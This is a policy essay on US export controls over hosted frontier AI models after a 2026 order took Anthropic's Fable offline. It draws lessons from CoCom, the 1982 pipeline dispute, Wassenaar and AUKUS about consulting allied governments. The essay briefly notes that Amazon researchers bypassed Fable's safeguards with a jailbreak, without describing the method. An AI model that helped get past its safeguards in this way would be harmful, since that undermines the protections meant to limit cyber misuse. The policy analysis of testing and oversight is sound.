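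The argument that controls are futile is also weaker for a hosted model. No American order could remove Karn's code from the foreign websites that had carried it for years, but Anthropic took Fable offline worldwide within five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. Controls can still be futile if foreigners have good substitutes, but substitutes are harder to judge for AI. Two programs with the same encryption method and key length offer much the same secrecy, while two models that find the same simple flaw may differ greatly on a hard one.

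The 30-day deadline is the part of the 2000 rule most worth copying, because it made officials responsible for acting in time. The case for a deadline is stronger with hosted models because mistakes are easier to limit. The government could never recall an encryption program once foreigners had copies. If BIS lets a dangerous hosted model through by mistake, it can still stop further use, though it can't recover what attackers have already learned. But thirty days may be too long. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days and Fable was offline for 18, so a routine 30-day wait would delay every new model longer than either episode did.

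A single review would not be enough for a hosted model. An encryption program stays the same after review, but a hosted model can become more dangerous when someone finds a new jailbreak or its provider loosens the safeguards. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards within days of its release, despite the earlier testing. Officials would therefore need a way to reopen a review, which would expose customers to a risk that buyers of encryption didn't face. If Washington had tightened the rules in 2001, the bank in Warsaw would still have had its program, whereas a bank that relies on a hosted model can lose access overnight. Permission to offer a hosted model is therefore worth much less without some protection against sudden withdrawal.

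Treating government and private customers differently wouldn't work well for AI services either. American intelligence agencies cared most about foreign governments' secrets, so they could tolerate sales of encryption to private buyers. A model that can break into computer systems is dangerous in private hands too, and the provider of a public chatbot knows much less about its users than a company selling specialized security software to a ministry knows about its customer.

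The 2000 rule let American companies share encryption technology with their foreign staff in the United States without a review or a license. This exception would be easy to copy. If the June order had included a similar one, Anthropic's foreign employees could have kept working on Fable's safeguards while it was offline.

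## Consulting partner governments before access is cut

By the end of 2000, the United States had adjusted its encryption export rules to keep pace with its allies, so a company in Warsaw could buy American encryption about as easily as one in Paris. The June 2026 order, by contrast, treated a Polish engineer and a Russian intelligence officer alike. Nothing on the public record suggests that any partner government heard about the order beforehand.

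### Five degrees of involvement

By Anthropic's account, American officials telephoned the company at 1 p.m. on June 12, which was 7 p.m. in Warsaw. The letter followed at 11:21 p.m. Warsaw time. Washington could have involved the Polish government to five different degrees:

| Degree | What the Polish government gets | What it costs Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Told afterwards | An explanation on Saturday morning | Nothing at first, then some of its partners' trust |
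| Told beforehand | A call on Friday evening | A risk of leaks |
| Asked for a view | A chance to argue for a narrower order | Time, some of its evidence, and a willingness to change the order |
| Agreed exemption | Continued access for the Polish users it covers | Months of negotiation in advance, and a promise that is awkward to break |
| Shared decision | A vote on the order | The power to act alone |

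A warning has some value even if it comes too late to change the decision. With four hours' notice, a Polish ministry could have moved urgent work to another model. But consultation requires officials to ask the partner government for its view while they can still act on the answer.

Governments can negotiate an exemption before an emergency, so that the discussion doesn't delay action during one. The United States has done this for chips. In a rule published in the Federal Register, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into a more favored group of countries from July 10, 2026, and gave its government and approved companies license-free access to advanced chips. The exemption took about 14 months from May 2025, when the two governments agreed on a framework for it.

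It didn't cover hosted models. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, said in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* that partners should be "included in the process" so that governments apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed." Sharing the decision would go further. Western governments did this during the Cold War through CoCom, a committee that agreed on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc.

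### Allied reactions to the June order

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong "if we just accept this, don't take the lesson" and fail to diversify. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* also reports that French President Emmanuel Macron, speaking in Nice two days after the order, promoted work with India on AI that would be "reliable, open and safe." European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen stressed the common interest, saying that Europe and the United States use each other's technology and have connected financial systems, and that people and companies on both sides should be able to use the best models safely, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026).

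Other politicians were blunter. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, accused the United States of holding a "kill-switch" over essential technologies, and his Dutch colleague Bart Groothuis warned of "digital colonization." Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*).

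Most of these politicians responded to their dependence by calling for European or Canadian alternatives rather than a right to be heard before the next order. That is understandable, since Washington could ignore such a right, but alternatives will take years, and Washington could have telephoned partner governments that Friday.

### The trusted-partner talks at Evian

The G7 leaders met in Evian-les-Bains, France, from June 15 to 17, while both models were offline. At the opening dinner, several delegates talked to American representatives, mainly Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites three diplomats, one of whom said the partners could be countries or companies.

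It matters whether the trusted partners are countries or companies. If Poland were a trusted partner, the Warsaw engineer would qualify, but Anthropic would have to work out which of its users were Polish. If the partners were companies, Anthropic could check a large Polish bank fairly easily, but the engineer's firm might never get on the list.

The White House was noncommittal. *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quoted an official as saying that the administration had "an open line of communication with our allies." On the same day, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report that the administration would refuse access.

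On June 17 the leaders promised in a joint statement to cooperate more closely on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. At a closed lunch that day, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international testing forum. Canada welcomed the coalition, but nobody made a binding commitment, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026).

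The trusted-partner scheme doesn't seem to have lasted through the summer. Lutnick's exemptions of June 26 went only to American organizations, and after he withdrew the order nobody needed an exemption. But in September Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, only to "a set of U.S. organizations," and said it was still working with the government to add international partners. If the G7 had agreed on a standing exemption, at least some foreign partners should have had the new model from the start.

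### Who may test Mythos?

The European Union had sought access to Mythos since the spring, and accounts differ on whether it succeeded. Shamir writes that it gained access about two months after the first American organizations did. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes an early June agreement between the EU and Anthropic that covered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. But Reuters reported in mid-June that the EU was still seeking access, and on July 1 a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about it. Perhaps the EU had reached an agreement, but the order came before ENISA could make much use of it. Regnier said the EU had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

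The EU's agreement was with Anthropic, and a company can't promise access that its own government may forbid. The EU would have needed a promise from the US government too.

Britain started from a better position. It was one of the few countries that could evaluate Mythos early on (Stanciuc, 2026, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*), and its AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards. It lost that advantage in September, when the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the request and that Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1.

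Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That is sensible if a new model can find flaws in government software. But British agencies also have software to protect, and officials gave no public time limit for the American head start. A senior official defended the request by saying the companies were American and "this has been our policy with every new frontier model." That may be true if American agencies also got access to Fable first, but nobody had published such a policy.

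The administration soon reversed itself and let developers give the institute early access again, according to an October 11 Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), also citing the Telegraph, attributes the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The administration therefore did listen to the British government, but only after British testers had missed early access to a model. A government with a less useful testing institute might have had to wait longer.

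### Tiers and named countries

Partners had also complained about the AI Diffusion Rule. It put ten of the EU's 27 members in the group that could buy advanced chips most freely, and the other 17, including Poland, in the middle group. In January 2025, European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected, saying the whole EU should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

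The EU's objection to the AI Diffusion Rule was practical as well as diplomatic. Goods move freely within the EU's single market, but under the rule a company that moved its chips from Berlin to Warsaw could have needed an American license. American officials could have learned of this by asking Brussels before they assigned countries to tiers. Morrison Foerster notes that the Trump administration dropped the rule amid protests from partners and industry.

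In its November 2026 rule, BIS singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that chips sent there would end up in China. The public record shows no consultation with any of the five before the announcement, and the responses from Malaysia and Singapore suggest there was little or none.

Singapore's ministries said they were "studying the details of this new measure carefully" and consulting American authorities, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Discussing the details with partner governments in advance would reduce their need to study them after a measure is announced.

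On November 18, two days after BIS put the rule on display and a day before it took effect, Malaysian Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani was still waiting for Washington to communicate the requirements officially. Bernama's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once it did. His questions were still basic. He wanted to know how licensing would work and what the rule meant for data centers that serve other companies, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Johari nevertheless told operators to comply.

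By December 1 the Malaysian government had found that enforcement was a problem. Johari asked Washington for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, so that Malaysia could stop them from sending the chips on to other countries (AsiaOne, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026). "How do they expect us to enforce," he asked parliament, when his officials had no proper records of the customers (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026).

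The other was the rule's scope. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). That leaves most of the disagreement unresolved, because BIS had already made an exception for companies with American parents. Although Anwar can't change an American rule, he can decide how hard Malaysian officials work to enforce it.

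### Does Washington need its partners?

The usual argument for consulting partners has three premises:

1. Partners control parts of the AI supply chain.
2. Controls fail if partners supply what the restricting government withholds.
3. Partners that fear a cut-off build or buy substitutes.

If all three are true, a government that ignores its partners undermines its own controls.

The supply chain premise is plainly true of chips. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States can't slow China's progress much without the countries that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. In 2023, after exports of chipmaking equipment to China had surged, Washington had to persuade Japan to restrict its own exports.

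Allies' role in chipmaking gives them much less power over a hosted model. Fable already runs on chips that allied companies helped to make, so the Dutch government can't restore access by withholding chipmaking machines. It could threaten to slow the next generation of chips, but that would also hurt Dutch industry. The EU and several European governments made no such threat in June. Axios reports that they joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, about two weeks after the order, while Fable was still offline.

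Shamir suggests that Europe could gain influence by building data centers, because American AI companies are short of computing power. A reader commented that the location of the machines wouldn't matter, since the June order worked through Anthropic's duty to obey its own government. The reader is right that Washington would still have this legal authority, but officials might hesitate longer before using it if a company's European data centers supplied a fifth of its computing power.

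Whether partners would fill the gap also depends on what Washington restricts. A Japanese toolmaker can replace an American one, and a data center in Malaysia can rent out chips that are banned from export to China. Johari's request for customer records shows how much the November rule depends on local officials. But no partner had a substitute for Fable ready in June. Users who lost it could turn to GPT-5.5, which is also American, or to Chinese models, which reportedly do most of what Fable does, according to the German Marshall Fund author. Consulting Warsaw or Paris would not have stopped users from switching to either.

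There is better evidence that partners look for substitutes. Stamos said companies were rushing to sign backup contracts for non-American models with published weights. Tom's Hardware reports that France cited the Anthropic order when it announced it was replacing the American data company Palantir with a French supplier. A government rarely makes such a change because of one event, however. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments had decided to work with American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't." Cohere would profit from that decision, so Bhadelia may be overstating it.

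Partners would struggle to build a true rival to the best American models. Shamir points out that Meta still trails OpenAI and Anthropic, even though its planned investment for 2026, $125 billion, exceeds Germany's defense budget. In the short run, fear of a cut-off therefore mostly pushes partners toward cheaper models, including Chinese ones, a shift Washington presumably doesn't want either.

But consulting partners may not reduce this fear much. If American officials had consulted Poland on June 12 and then cut off its engineers anyway, the Polish government would have had nearly as much reason to look for substitutes. The substitutes argument therefore mainly supports exemptions.

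The best reason to consult partner governments about a hosted model is that they may know something useful about it. Britain's testers had already worked on Fable's safeguards and had no stake in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. They might have told American officials within a day or two whether Amazon's jailbreak was as serious as it sounded.

### Leaks, delay and lost leverage

Telling more governments makes a leak more likely. Suppose each government has a 2% chance of leaking a secret within a day, independently of the others. If Washington tells *n* governments, the chance of at least one leak is

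1 − 0.98^*n*,

or about 10% for five governments and 45% for thirty. That is a reason to start with a few partners, especially those that can test the model themselves.

The harm from a leak depends on what people can do with the warning. Companies can stockpile chips before a rule takes effect, which gave BIS a fairly good reason not to discuss its November rule widely with countries where it suspected diversion. Nobody can stockpile a hosted model in the same way, although spies could use it heavily for a few hours. Officials had also already accepted some of that risk on June 12, since Anthropic knew by early afternoon that they wanted the models offline.

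Delay is no longer a serious problem once the model is off. Even if officials had no time to call anyone on Friday, they could have asked for partners' views on Saturday and still had more than two weeks to use the answers.

A government that only consults its partners can ignore bad advice. If partners shared the decision, one of the 27 EU members could use a veto to delay an urgent order, whether to protect a favored company or to win a concession on another issue.

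Washington would also lose some leverage by granting an exemption. Axios describes frontier models, chips and infrastructure as new instruments of American influence, and a government can't threaten to withdraw access it has promised to protect. European officials seem to expect such pressure. When Regnier described a planned dialogue with Washington on technology, he added that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation." But Washington also loses some leverage each time it cuts partners off, because they start preparing for another cutoff.

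The last objection is that companies in partner countries may have ties to rivals. American officials worried, for example, about a South Korean telecommunications company's access to an earlier Mythos model. Park notes that some Japanese policymakers and business leaders opposed the 2023 controls because Japanese firms rely heavily on Chinese customers. House Democrats are asking whether American officials mishandled an investigation into suspected chip diversion in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

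A partner government may well argue on behalf of such companies or warn them, but it may also know who owns them. If Washington had asked Seoul about the telecommunications company before the company got access, the answer might have confirmed or dispelled the suspicion. The objection is a good reason to exempt particular organizations after checking them, rather than everyone in a friendly country.

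### Would any of the proposals have helped on June 12?

The *trusted-partner scheme* would have been the most useful measure for Mythos 5. Anthropic had shared Mythos with organizations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. If Washington had already approved those organizations, Lutnick could have exempted them from the order, and Anthropic would have known exactly whose access to keep.

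Even if the order had exempted every citizen of the G7 and EU countries, Anthropic would probably still have turned Fable off for everyone, because it couldn't check users' nationality. A nationality exemption for the public only works if the provider already checks its users' identities, or if officials accept a rough test such as the country where an account is registered.

The German Marshall Fund author proposes a transatlantic working group on frontier AI, in which governments would resolve disputes over export controls before they cause friction. The author argues that existing export control bodies are too slow for this because they have many members, decide by consensus and take a long time to update their lists. The working group would build on Pax Silica, the Trusted Tech Alliance and a cybersecurity agreement that the United States and the EU have so far only committed to pursue.

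A working group could hardly have met between 1 p.m. and 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, but it could have helped the following week, when European officials had to raise the matter with Lutnick at a dinner. With a regular channel, they might have argued for adding ENISA or a European power company to the June 26 list. But the group would have to be required to meet within a day or two of an emergency order, and the author doesn't propose this. A strictly transatlantic group would also leave out Japan and South Korea, although the author wants it to lead to a wider coalition with common standards for access.

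Under *mutual recognition of testing*, each government would accept the other's test results instead of repeating the tests. For example, if Britain's institute found that a model's safeguards met an agreed standard, American officials would rely on that finding. The US–EU agreement on cybersecurity could be a starting point, but testing whether a router is secure is very different from testing what a model can do once someone gets past its safeguards.

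Amazon found the jailbreak after the earlier tests, so recognizing those tests would not have prevented the June order. A right to call for a quick joint retest would have been more useful. British and American testers could have spent the weekend running Amazon's prompts on Fable and on weaker models, and their results might have shortened the shutdown by a week or more.

Governments would also have to trust each other's testers, which has become harder. The White House finished its framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A European government can't sensibly recognize tests against a standard it hasn't seen. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's testing center had been asked to report informally to a White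 House office. If officials who want a restriction also supervise the testers, partners will reasonably want someone else to check the results.

The coalition that Amodei and Hassabis proposed at Evian would cover access to models, chip controls and cooperation on risks such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism, according to the German Marshall Fund author. Both men run companies that would gain from reliable access to allied markets, though that doesn't make the idea a bad one. A coalition would have helped on June 12 only if its members had already agreed on what each could do alone in an emergency and for how long. Altman's testing forum would have had the same limits as mutual recognition.

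None of these proposals includes the easiest step, which is for officials to call a short list of partner governments when they call the company. If they had done this, Fable would still have gone offline that night, but the Polish government would have known four hours earlier, and British testers could have started work on the jailbreak before midnight.

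## What earlier technology alliances show

During the Cold War, officials from the United States and its allies met in Paris every week to decide which technology to keep from communist countries. This was more dependable than relying on officials to call each other in an emergency, when they may forget. Later groups consulted more loosely or had fewer members. Almost all of these groups took weeks, months or years to do what Lutnick did in an afternoon.

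### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, had no treaty, and its members had no legal duty to follow its decisions. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), written for the US Congress, says CoCom's members probably never put their agreement in writing. Seven Western governments started CoCom, which had 15 members by 1953, including Japan. Members kept its work secret, partly because open debate among voters about the embargo might have forced some European governments to leave.

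CoCom kept one list of weapons, one of nuclear items and one of industrial goods with military potential, such as computers and jet engines. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive industrial goods to communist countries unless every member approved an exception.

Suppose a French company wanted to sell a listed computer to a bank in Warsaw in 1977, when Poland was on the other side of the Cold War:

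1. The company applied to the French government, which sent the request to CoCom if it supported the sale.
2. Every other member reviewed the computer's specifications, the buyer and the intended use.
3. Members had 18 days to decide. If they didn't, they took up the request again two weeks later, and France could allow further extensions a week at a time.
4. If everyone agreed, France could license the sale. One objection was enough to block it.

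France could still invoke its national interest and go ahead, but members did this only about a dozen times in 30 years. If the computer contained American parts, the company might also need a separate US license.

Members considered 1,087 requests in 1977. They approved 836 and rejected 31, governments withdrew 44, and 176 were still pending. The United States objected to 30 of the 31 rejected requests. It filed 419 requests itself, and its partners rejected none of them.

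Those figures help explain why many Europeans suspected that Washington was using its veto to help American companies. A French official described the supposed strategy as blocking a rival's sale until American industry had the product too. A more innocent explanation for the number of American requests was that American companies led the world in computers, which needed exceptions more than most goods. A panel that visited Europe and Asia in the 1980s looked for evidence that the United States had abused the process for commercial gain and found none, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*.

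The United States also broke the 18-day deadline more than any other member. Requests went through several American departments, and some of the officials didn't know the deadline existed. Missing it had no consequence for them, because the sale stayed blocked until they answered. American licensing rules now treat a department as consenting if it misses its deadline.

The National Academies panel thought members should have to agree unanimously to add an item to CoCom's control list, but not to remove one. Otherwise, it argued, a single member could keep an outdated control in place, and the others would claim to support it but enforce it badly. CoCom gave partner governments a real say but did little to make controls predictable. The panel found CoCom's decisions even harder for companies to understand than those of national governments, and suggested publishing them after about six months,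 without commercial secrets.

American aid helped hold CoCom together at first. In 1949, Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in aid and did only about $1.8 billion of trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, yet the group lasted until March 1994. Its members disagreed about computers, but they all wanted to keep military technology from the Soviet Union.

### The Siberian gas pipeline

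CoCom's members had agreed to withhold technology that would help the Soviet military, but not to use exports as a political punishment. In 1982, this difference caused the worst dispute in CoCom's history.

On December 13, 1981, Poland's communist government declared martial law and began arresting leaders of Solidarity, a labor union with nine million members. NATO had prepared joint sanctions in case Soviet troops invaded Poland. But it had no agreed plan for a crackdown by the Polish government itself, as Nephew (2019) explains in *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy*. On December 29, President Reagan suspended licenses for American companies to sell oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. European governments reportedly had five hours' warning. Their companies were supplying a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe, and much of its equipment relied on American technology.

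The Reagan administration then consulted its allies for almost six months. The State Department offered to leave existing European contracts alone if Europe raised the Soviet Union's borrowing costs. It thought France had agreed to push for limits on Soviet credit in return for American help in supporting the franc. But the Defense Department opposed any deal that spared the pipeline, and Reagan refused to honor the one with France. On June 18, 1982, he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under license.

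The European Community (1982) protested that the United States had acted "retroactively and without sufficient consultation." European companies had signed their contracts before the restriction existed. Some suppliers that used no American technology would also lose business if the European part of the project stopped. The Community also warned that links with American companies would be worth less "if contracts could be nullified at any time" by Washington.

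American practice gave the Europeans a good argument. An earlier American embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union had let exporters honor existing contracts. Reagan had since lifted that embargo and refused to reimpose it, so American farmers kept selling to the Soviet Union while European factories were supposed to stop.

In late July, British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher told Parliament that it was wrong for one powerful country to prevent companies from fulfilling existing contracts. European governments then ordered their companies to deliver. France threatened to requisition the factory of Dresser-France, a subsidiary of an American company. Washington barred the companies that delivered from trading with the United States, but the ban also hurt their American partners, and members of Congress began preparing to reverse the sanctions.

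Reagan gave way and lifted the sanctions on November 13. In *Reagan letter to Thatcher* (1982), written the day before, he asked her to approve his announcement, acknowledging that "time is short." He called the outcome a "victory for the Western Alliance" and said he expected joint policies on energy, technology and credit within months. The British and French foreign ministers said he had acted on his own, not as part of a bargain. The letter partly supports them, since it calls the lifting "my separate decision." But Thatcher's statement in UK Parliament's *Soviet pipeline sanctions* also welcomed the "successful conclusion" of talks on economic relations with the East. The talks probably let Reagan abandon an already failing policy with dignity. European companies signed another $1.5 billion of contracts with the Soviet Union in the next six months.

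The allies met often between January and June, but the American officials who negotiated with them could not commit the President, so more meetings would not have prevented this dispute. European diplomats had a similar problem at Evian in 2026, when they raised the subject of trusted partners with Lutnick and the White House would not commit itself.

### What Toshiba and Kongsberg sold

CoCom's other crisis began when two companies lied to their own governments. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four huge machines for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computers that controlled them. The machines could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, and CoCom prohibited the sale of machines with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine therefore told Japan's trade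 ministry that it was exporting a simpler two-axis model, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computers were for the simpler model.

Both ministries approved the exports, so the other members had no exception request to review. The sales became public in 1987. In one account, an employee of a Japanese trading company reported them to CoCom after trying to blackmail colleagues. In another, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. The cost to the US Navy was highly uncertain, with estimates ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion.

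Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, hired more inspectors and raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five. A Tokyo court fined the company only $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary but charged only one of eight suspects, because the two-year limit for prosecuting export violations had run out.

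Members of Congress wanted to punish the companies as well. In papers collected in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987), the State Department objected that governments would be less willing to cooperate if the United States responded by sanctioning their companies. Japanese officials said that stopping sensitive exports from Japan was their responsibility. Congress imposed sanctions anyway in 1988. The National Archives' *Executive Orders* records that, with some exceptions, American agencies could not buy from the two subsidiaries or their parent companies for three years.

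The State Department's argument is strong for AI services because a partner government may be the first to notice misuse. If a Japanese power company with access to Mythos let a Russian hacker use its account, Japanese officials would have more reason to report it knowing that Washington would cut off only that company and not other Japanese users. But the Toshiba case shows why Washington might hesitate to rely on a partner's checks. How well an exemption for Japanese organizations worked would depend on Japan's ability to find out who was using their accounts.

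### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Thirty-three countries replaced CoCom with the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996. It now has 42 members, including Russia. Members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items to control, but each government decides whether to license a sale, and no other member can veto it. This principle is known as *national discretion*.

Members tell each other about some refusals. For example, if Germany refuses to license a sensitive machine tool for a company in Dubai, it should report the refusal to the other members within 60 days. Italy may still sell the same tool to the same company, but if it does so within three years of the refusal, it should report the sale within 60 days. Germany could therefore learn about the sale two months after the tool arrived.

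The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, has a better procedure for dual-use nuclear equipment. Before members approve a sale, they are supposed to consult any government that refused an essentially identical one. Italy could still decide to sell, but Germany would first have a chance to explain, for example, that the company in Dubai had links to a weapons program. Consultation delays the sale a little and may require Germany to share some intelligence.

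The order of events matters even more for AI services. A company that loses access to Claude on suspicion of working for Russian intelligence can open an account with a French provider the same day. Telling French officials 60 days later would be nearly useless, but a quick warning would let them investigate the company before it had used the French model for long. They would need to know enough about the suspicion to judge it for themselves.

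Wassenaar's lists would be no help in an emergency either. CSIS writes that members usually get only one chance a year to add an item, that every member must agree, and that an addition can take up to three years even in favorable circumstances. By comparison, Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after about three months. Russia has also begun blocking controls that members would normally have accepted, according to Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy*. Some other members have responded by coordinating controls informally without Russia, which diplomats call "Wassenaar minus one."

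### Dutch and Japanese chip equipment

A smaller group can agree faster, but it may still take months. The United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and then asked the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of that equipment, to do the same. Both governments announced controls in March 2023. Japan began enforcing them in July and the Netherlands in September.

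Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile. A Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. Chinese companies had an obvious reason to hurry, though they might have bought more equipment that summer anyway.

The partners' controls were also narrower. Dutch and Japanese engineers did not need a license to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, but American engineers did. American officials normally presumed they should deny licenses for the restricted exports to China, whereas Japanese officials reportedly did not.

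Differences in legal powers explain some of this. CSIS compared the powers of the United States and its main technology partners as they stood in March 2025:

| Type of control | United States | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| On listed items | Can single out one country and reach many goods made abroad | Can usually add items on their own, but generally can't single out China or reach goods made abroad |
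| On named buyers | Covers many Chinese AI and chip companies | The EU has to use sanctions; Japan's list covers only weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| On uses | Includes making advanced chips in China | Mostly limited to weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| On services | Includes helping China make advanced chips | Limited to weapons of mass destruction |

An export control that looks strict can fail if there is a gap in the government's legal powers. When Japan restricted exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese companies moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, whose products Japanese law didn't cover.

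But the law doesn't explain the whole delay in 2023, because the Netherlands and Japan already had the power to act. The Netherlands used an EU provision that lets member states restrict unlisted goods for public security, and Japan used a law from 1949. CSIS leaves open whether poor American diplomacy or a lack of political will held them back. China had also given them reasons to hesitate. Its ambassador to the Netherlands warned in 2022 that closer alignment with Washington would "not be without consequences."

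The law could be a bigger obstacle with a hosted model. Suppose Washington asked the Dutch government to stop a Dutch company from letting a Chinese lab use its model over the internet. Dutch officials could put the model's weights on a control list, but the lab would never receive the weights. American lawyers disagree about whether using a hosted model exports anything, and Dutch officials would face the same question. Dutch controls on services probably wouldn't apply unless the lab was working on weapons of mass destruction. EU sanctions on the lab would need the agreement of all 27 member states. A Dutch minister who wanted to help quickly might therefore have to ask parliament for a new law.

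### Rewards for equivalent controls

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licenses to export quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and other advanced technologies to most of the world. It also created a license exception for countries with equivalent controls, which gave partners a reason to adopt the American ones. BIS decides whether a country's controls are equivalent for each item and publishes the results in a table. An American company can therefore look up whether it may send a quantum computer to Britain without a license, and a country that isn't eligible can see what it would have to do to qualify.

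During the Cold War, Congress told officials to give countries outside CoCom the same licensing treatment as members if they adopted equivalent controls. The policy worked only in part, according to the National Academies. Neutral European countries agreed to stop some Western goods from passing through to the Soviet bloc, but mostly refused to restrict products they made themselves.

BIS couldn't simply extend the exception to hosted models, because the exception rewards countries for controlling their own exports of a technology, and most partners have no model like Fable to control. For Poland to qualify, the condition would have to cover how Polish organizations use an American model, such as whether they check who is behind each account and report misuse. Poland could start on those rules before any emergency, and Washington could publish what it expected.

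The United States made a similar bargain over weapons technology with Australia and Britain, its partners in the AUKUS security pact. In December 2023, Congress told the State Department to exempt the two countries from many license requirements once their export controls were comparable to American ones. The Department decided in April 2024 that they were not yet comparable. By then Australia had passed a law making it a crime to give controlled technology to many foreigners inside Australia without a permit, which resembles the American rule on deemed exports. The Department approved both countries in August, and the exemption took effect on September 1, almost three years after the leaders announced the pact.

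The AUKUS exemption covers only approved organizations in the three countries. A similar rule would suit a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to known organizations. But the exemption leaves out technologies that the State Department lists as too sensitive to share without a license. If an AI exemption had such a list, partners might be guaranteed access to last year's models but not to the new one their security agencies most wanted.

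AUKUS didn't protect British or Australian users in June 2026. Its exemption covers weapons technology that the State Department controls, but Lutnick's letter came from the Commerce Department.

### When the partner is the one cut off

These arrangements mostly helped partners deny technology to a rival, but in June 2026 the partners' own citizens lost access. CoCom's members shared an enemy and an interest in making the embargo work, whereas a Polish firm that lost Fable gained very little from the order unless the danger was real and the shutdown reduced it.

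The 1982 pipeline dispute is the closest precedent, because Washington restricted companies in allied countries without their governments' consent. The factories were in Europe, so France could threaten to take one over and deliver the equipment. European governments lacked that option in 2026, because nothing Polish officials could have seized in Warsaw would have restored Fable. Partners that can't resist an order once it is issued have more reason to seek guarantees beforehand.

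The Community's complaint about existing contracts applies only partly to a hosted model. An exporter can deliver the limited quantity of grain owed under an old contract and then stop, but a customer with a one-year contract for Fable can send it new prompts every day. If the model is dangerous, honoring the contract prolongs the danger. Officials could reasonably suspend such contracts in an emergency, but the emergency would not justify cutting off customers whose use posed little risk, such as a hospital checking its own software.

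Requiring every partner's approval before a shutdown would be far too slow, since CoCom's first deadline alone was 18 days. CoCom's practice of considering exceptions is more useful. After an emergency order, for example, Poland could ask that a named power company keep its access, and technical experts from a few governments could consider the request within a day.

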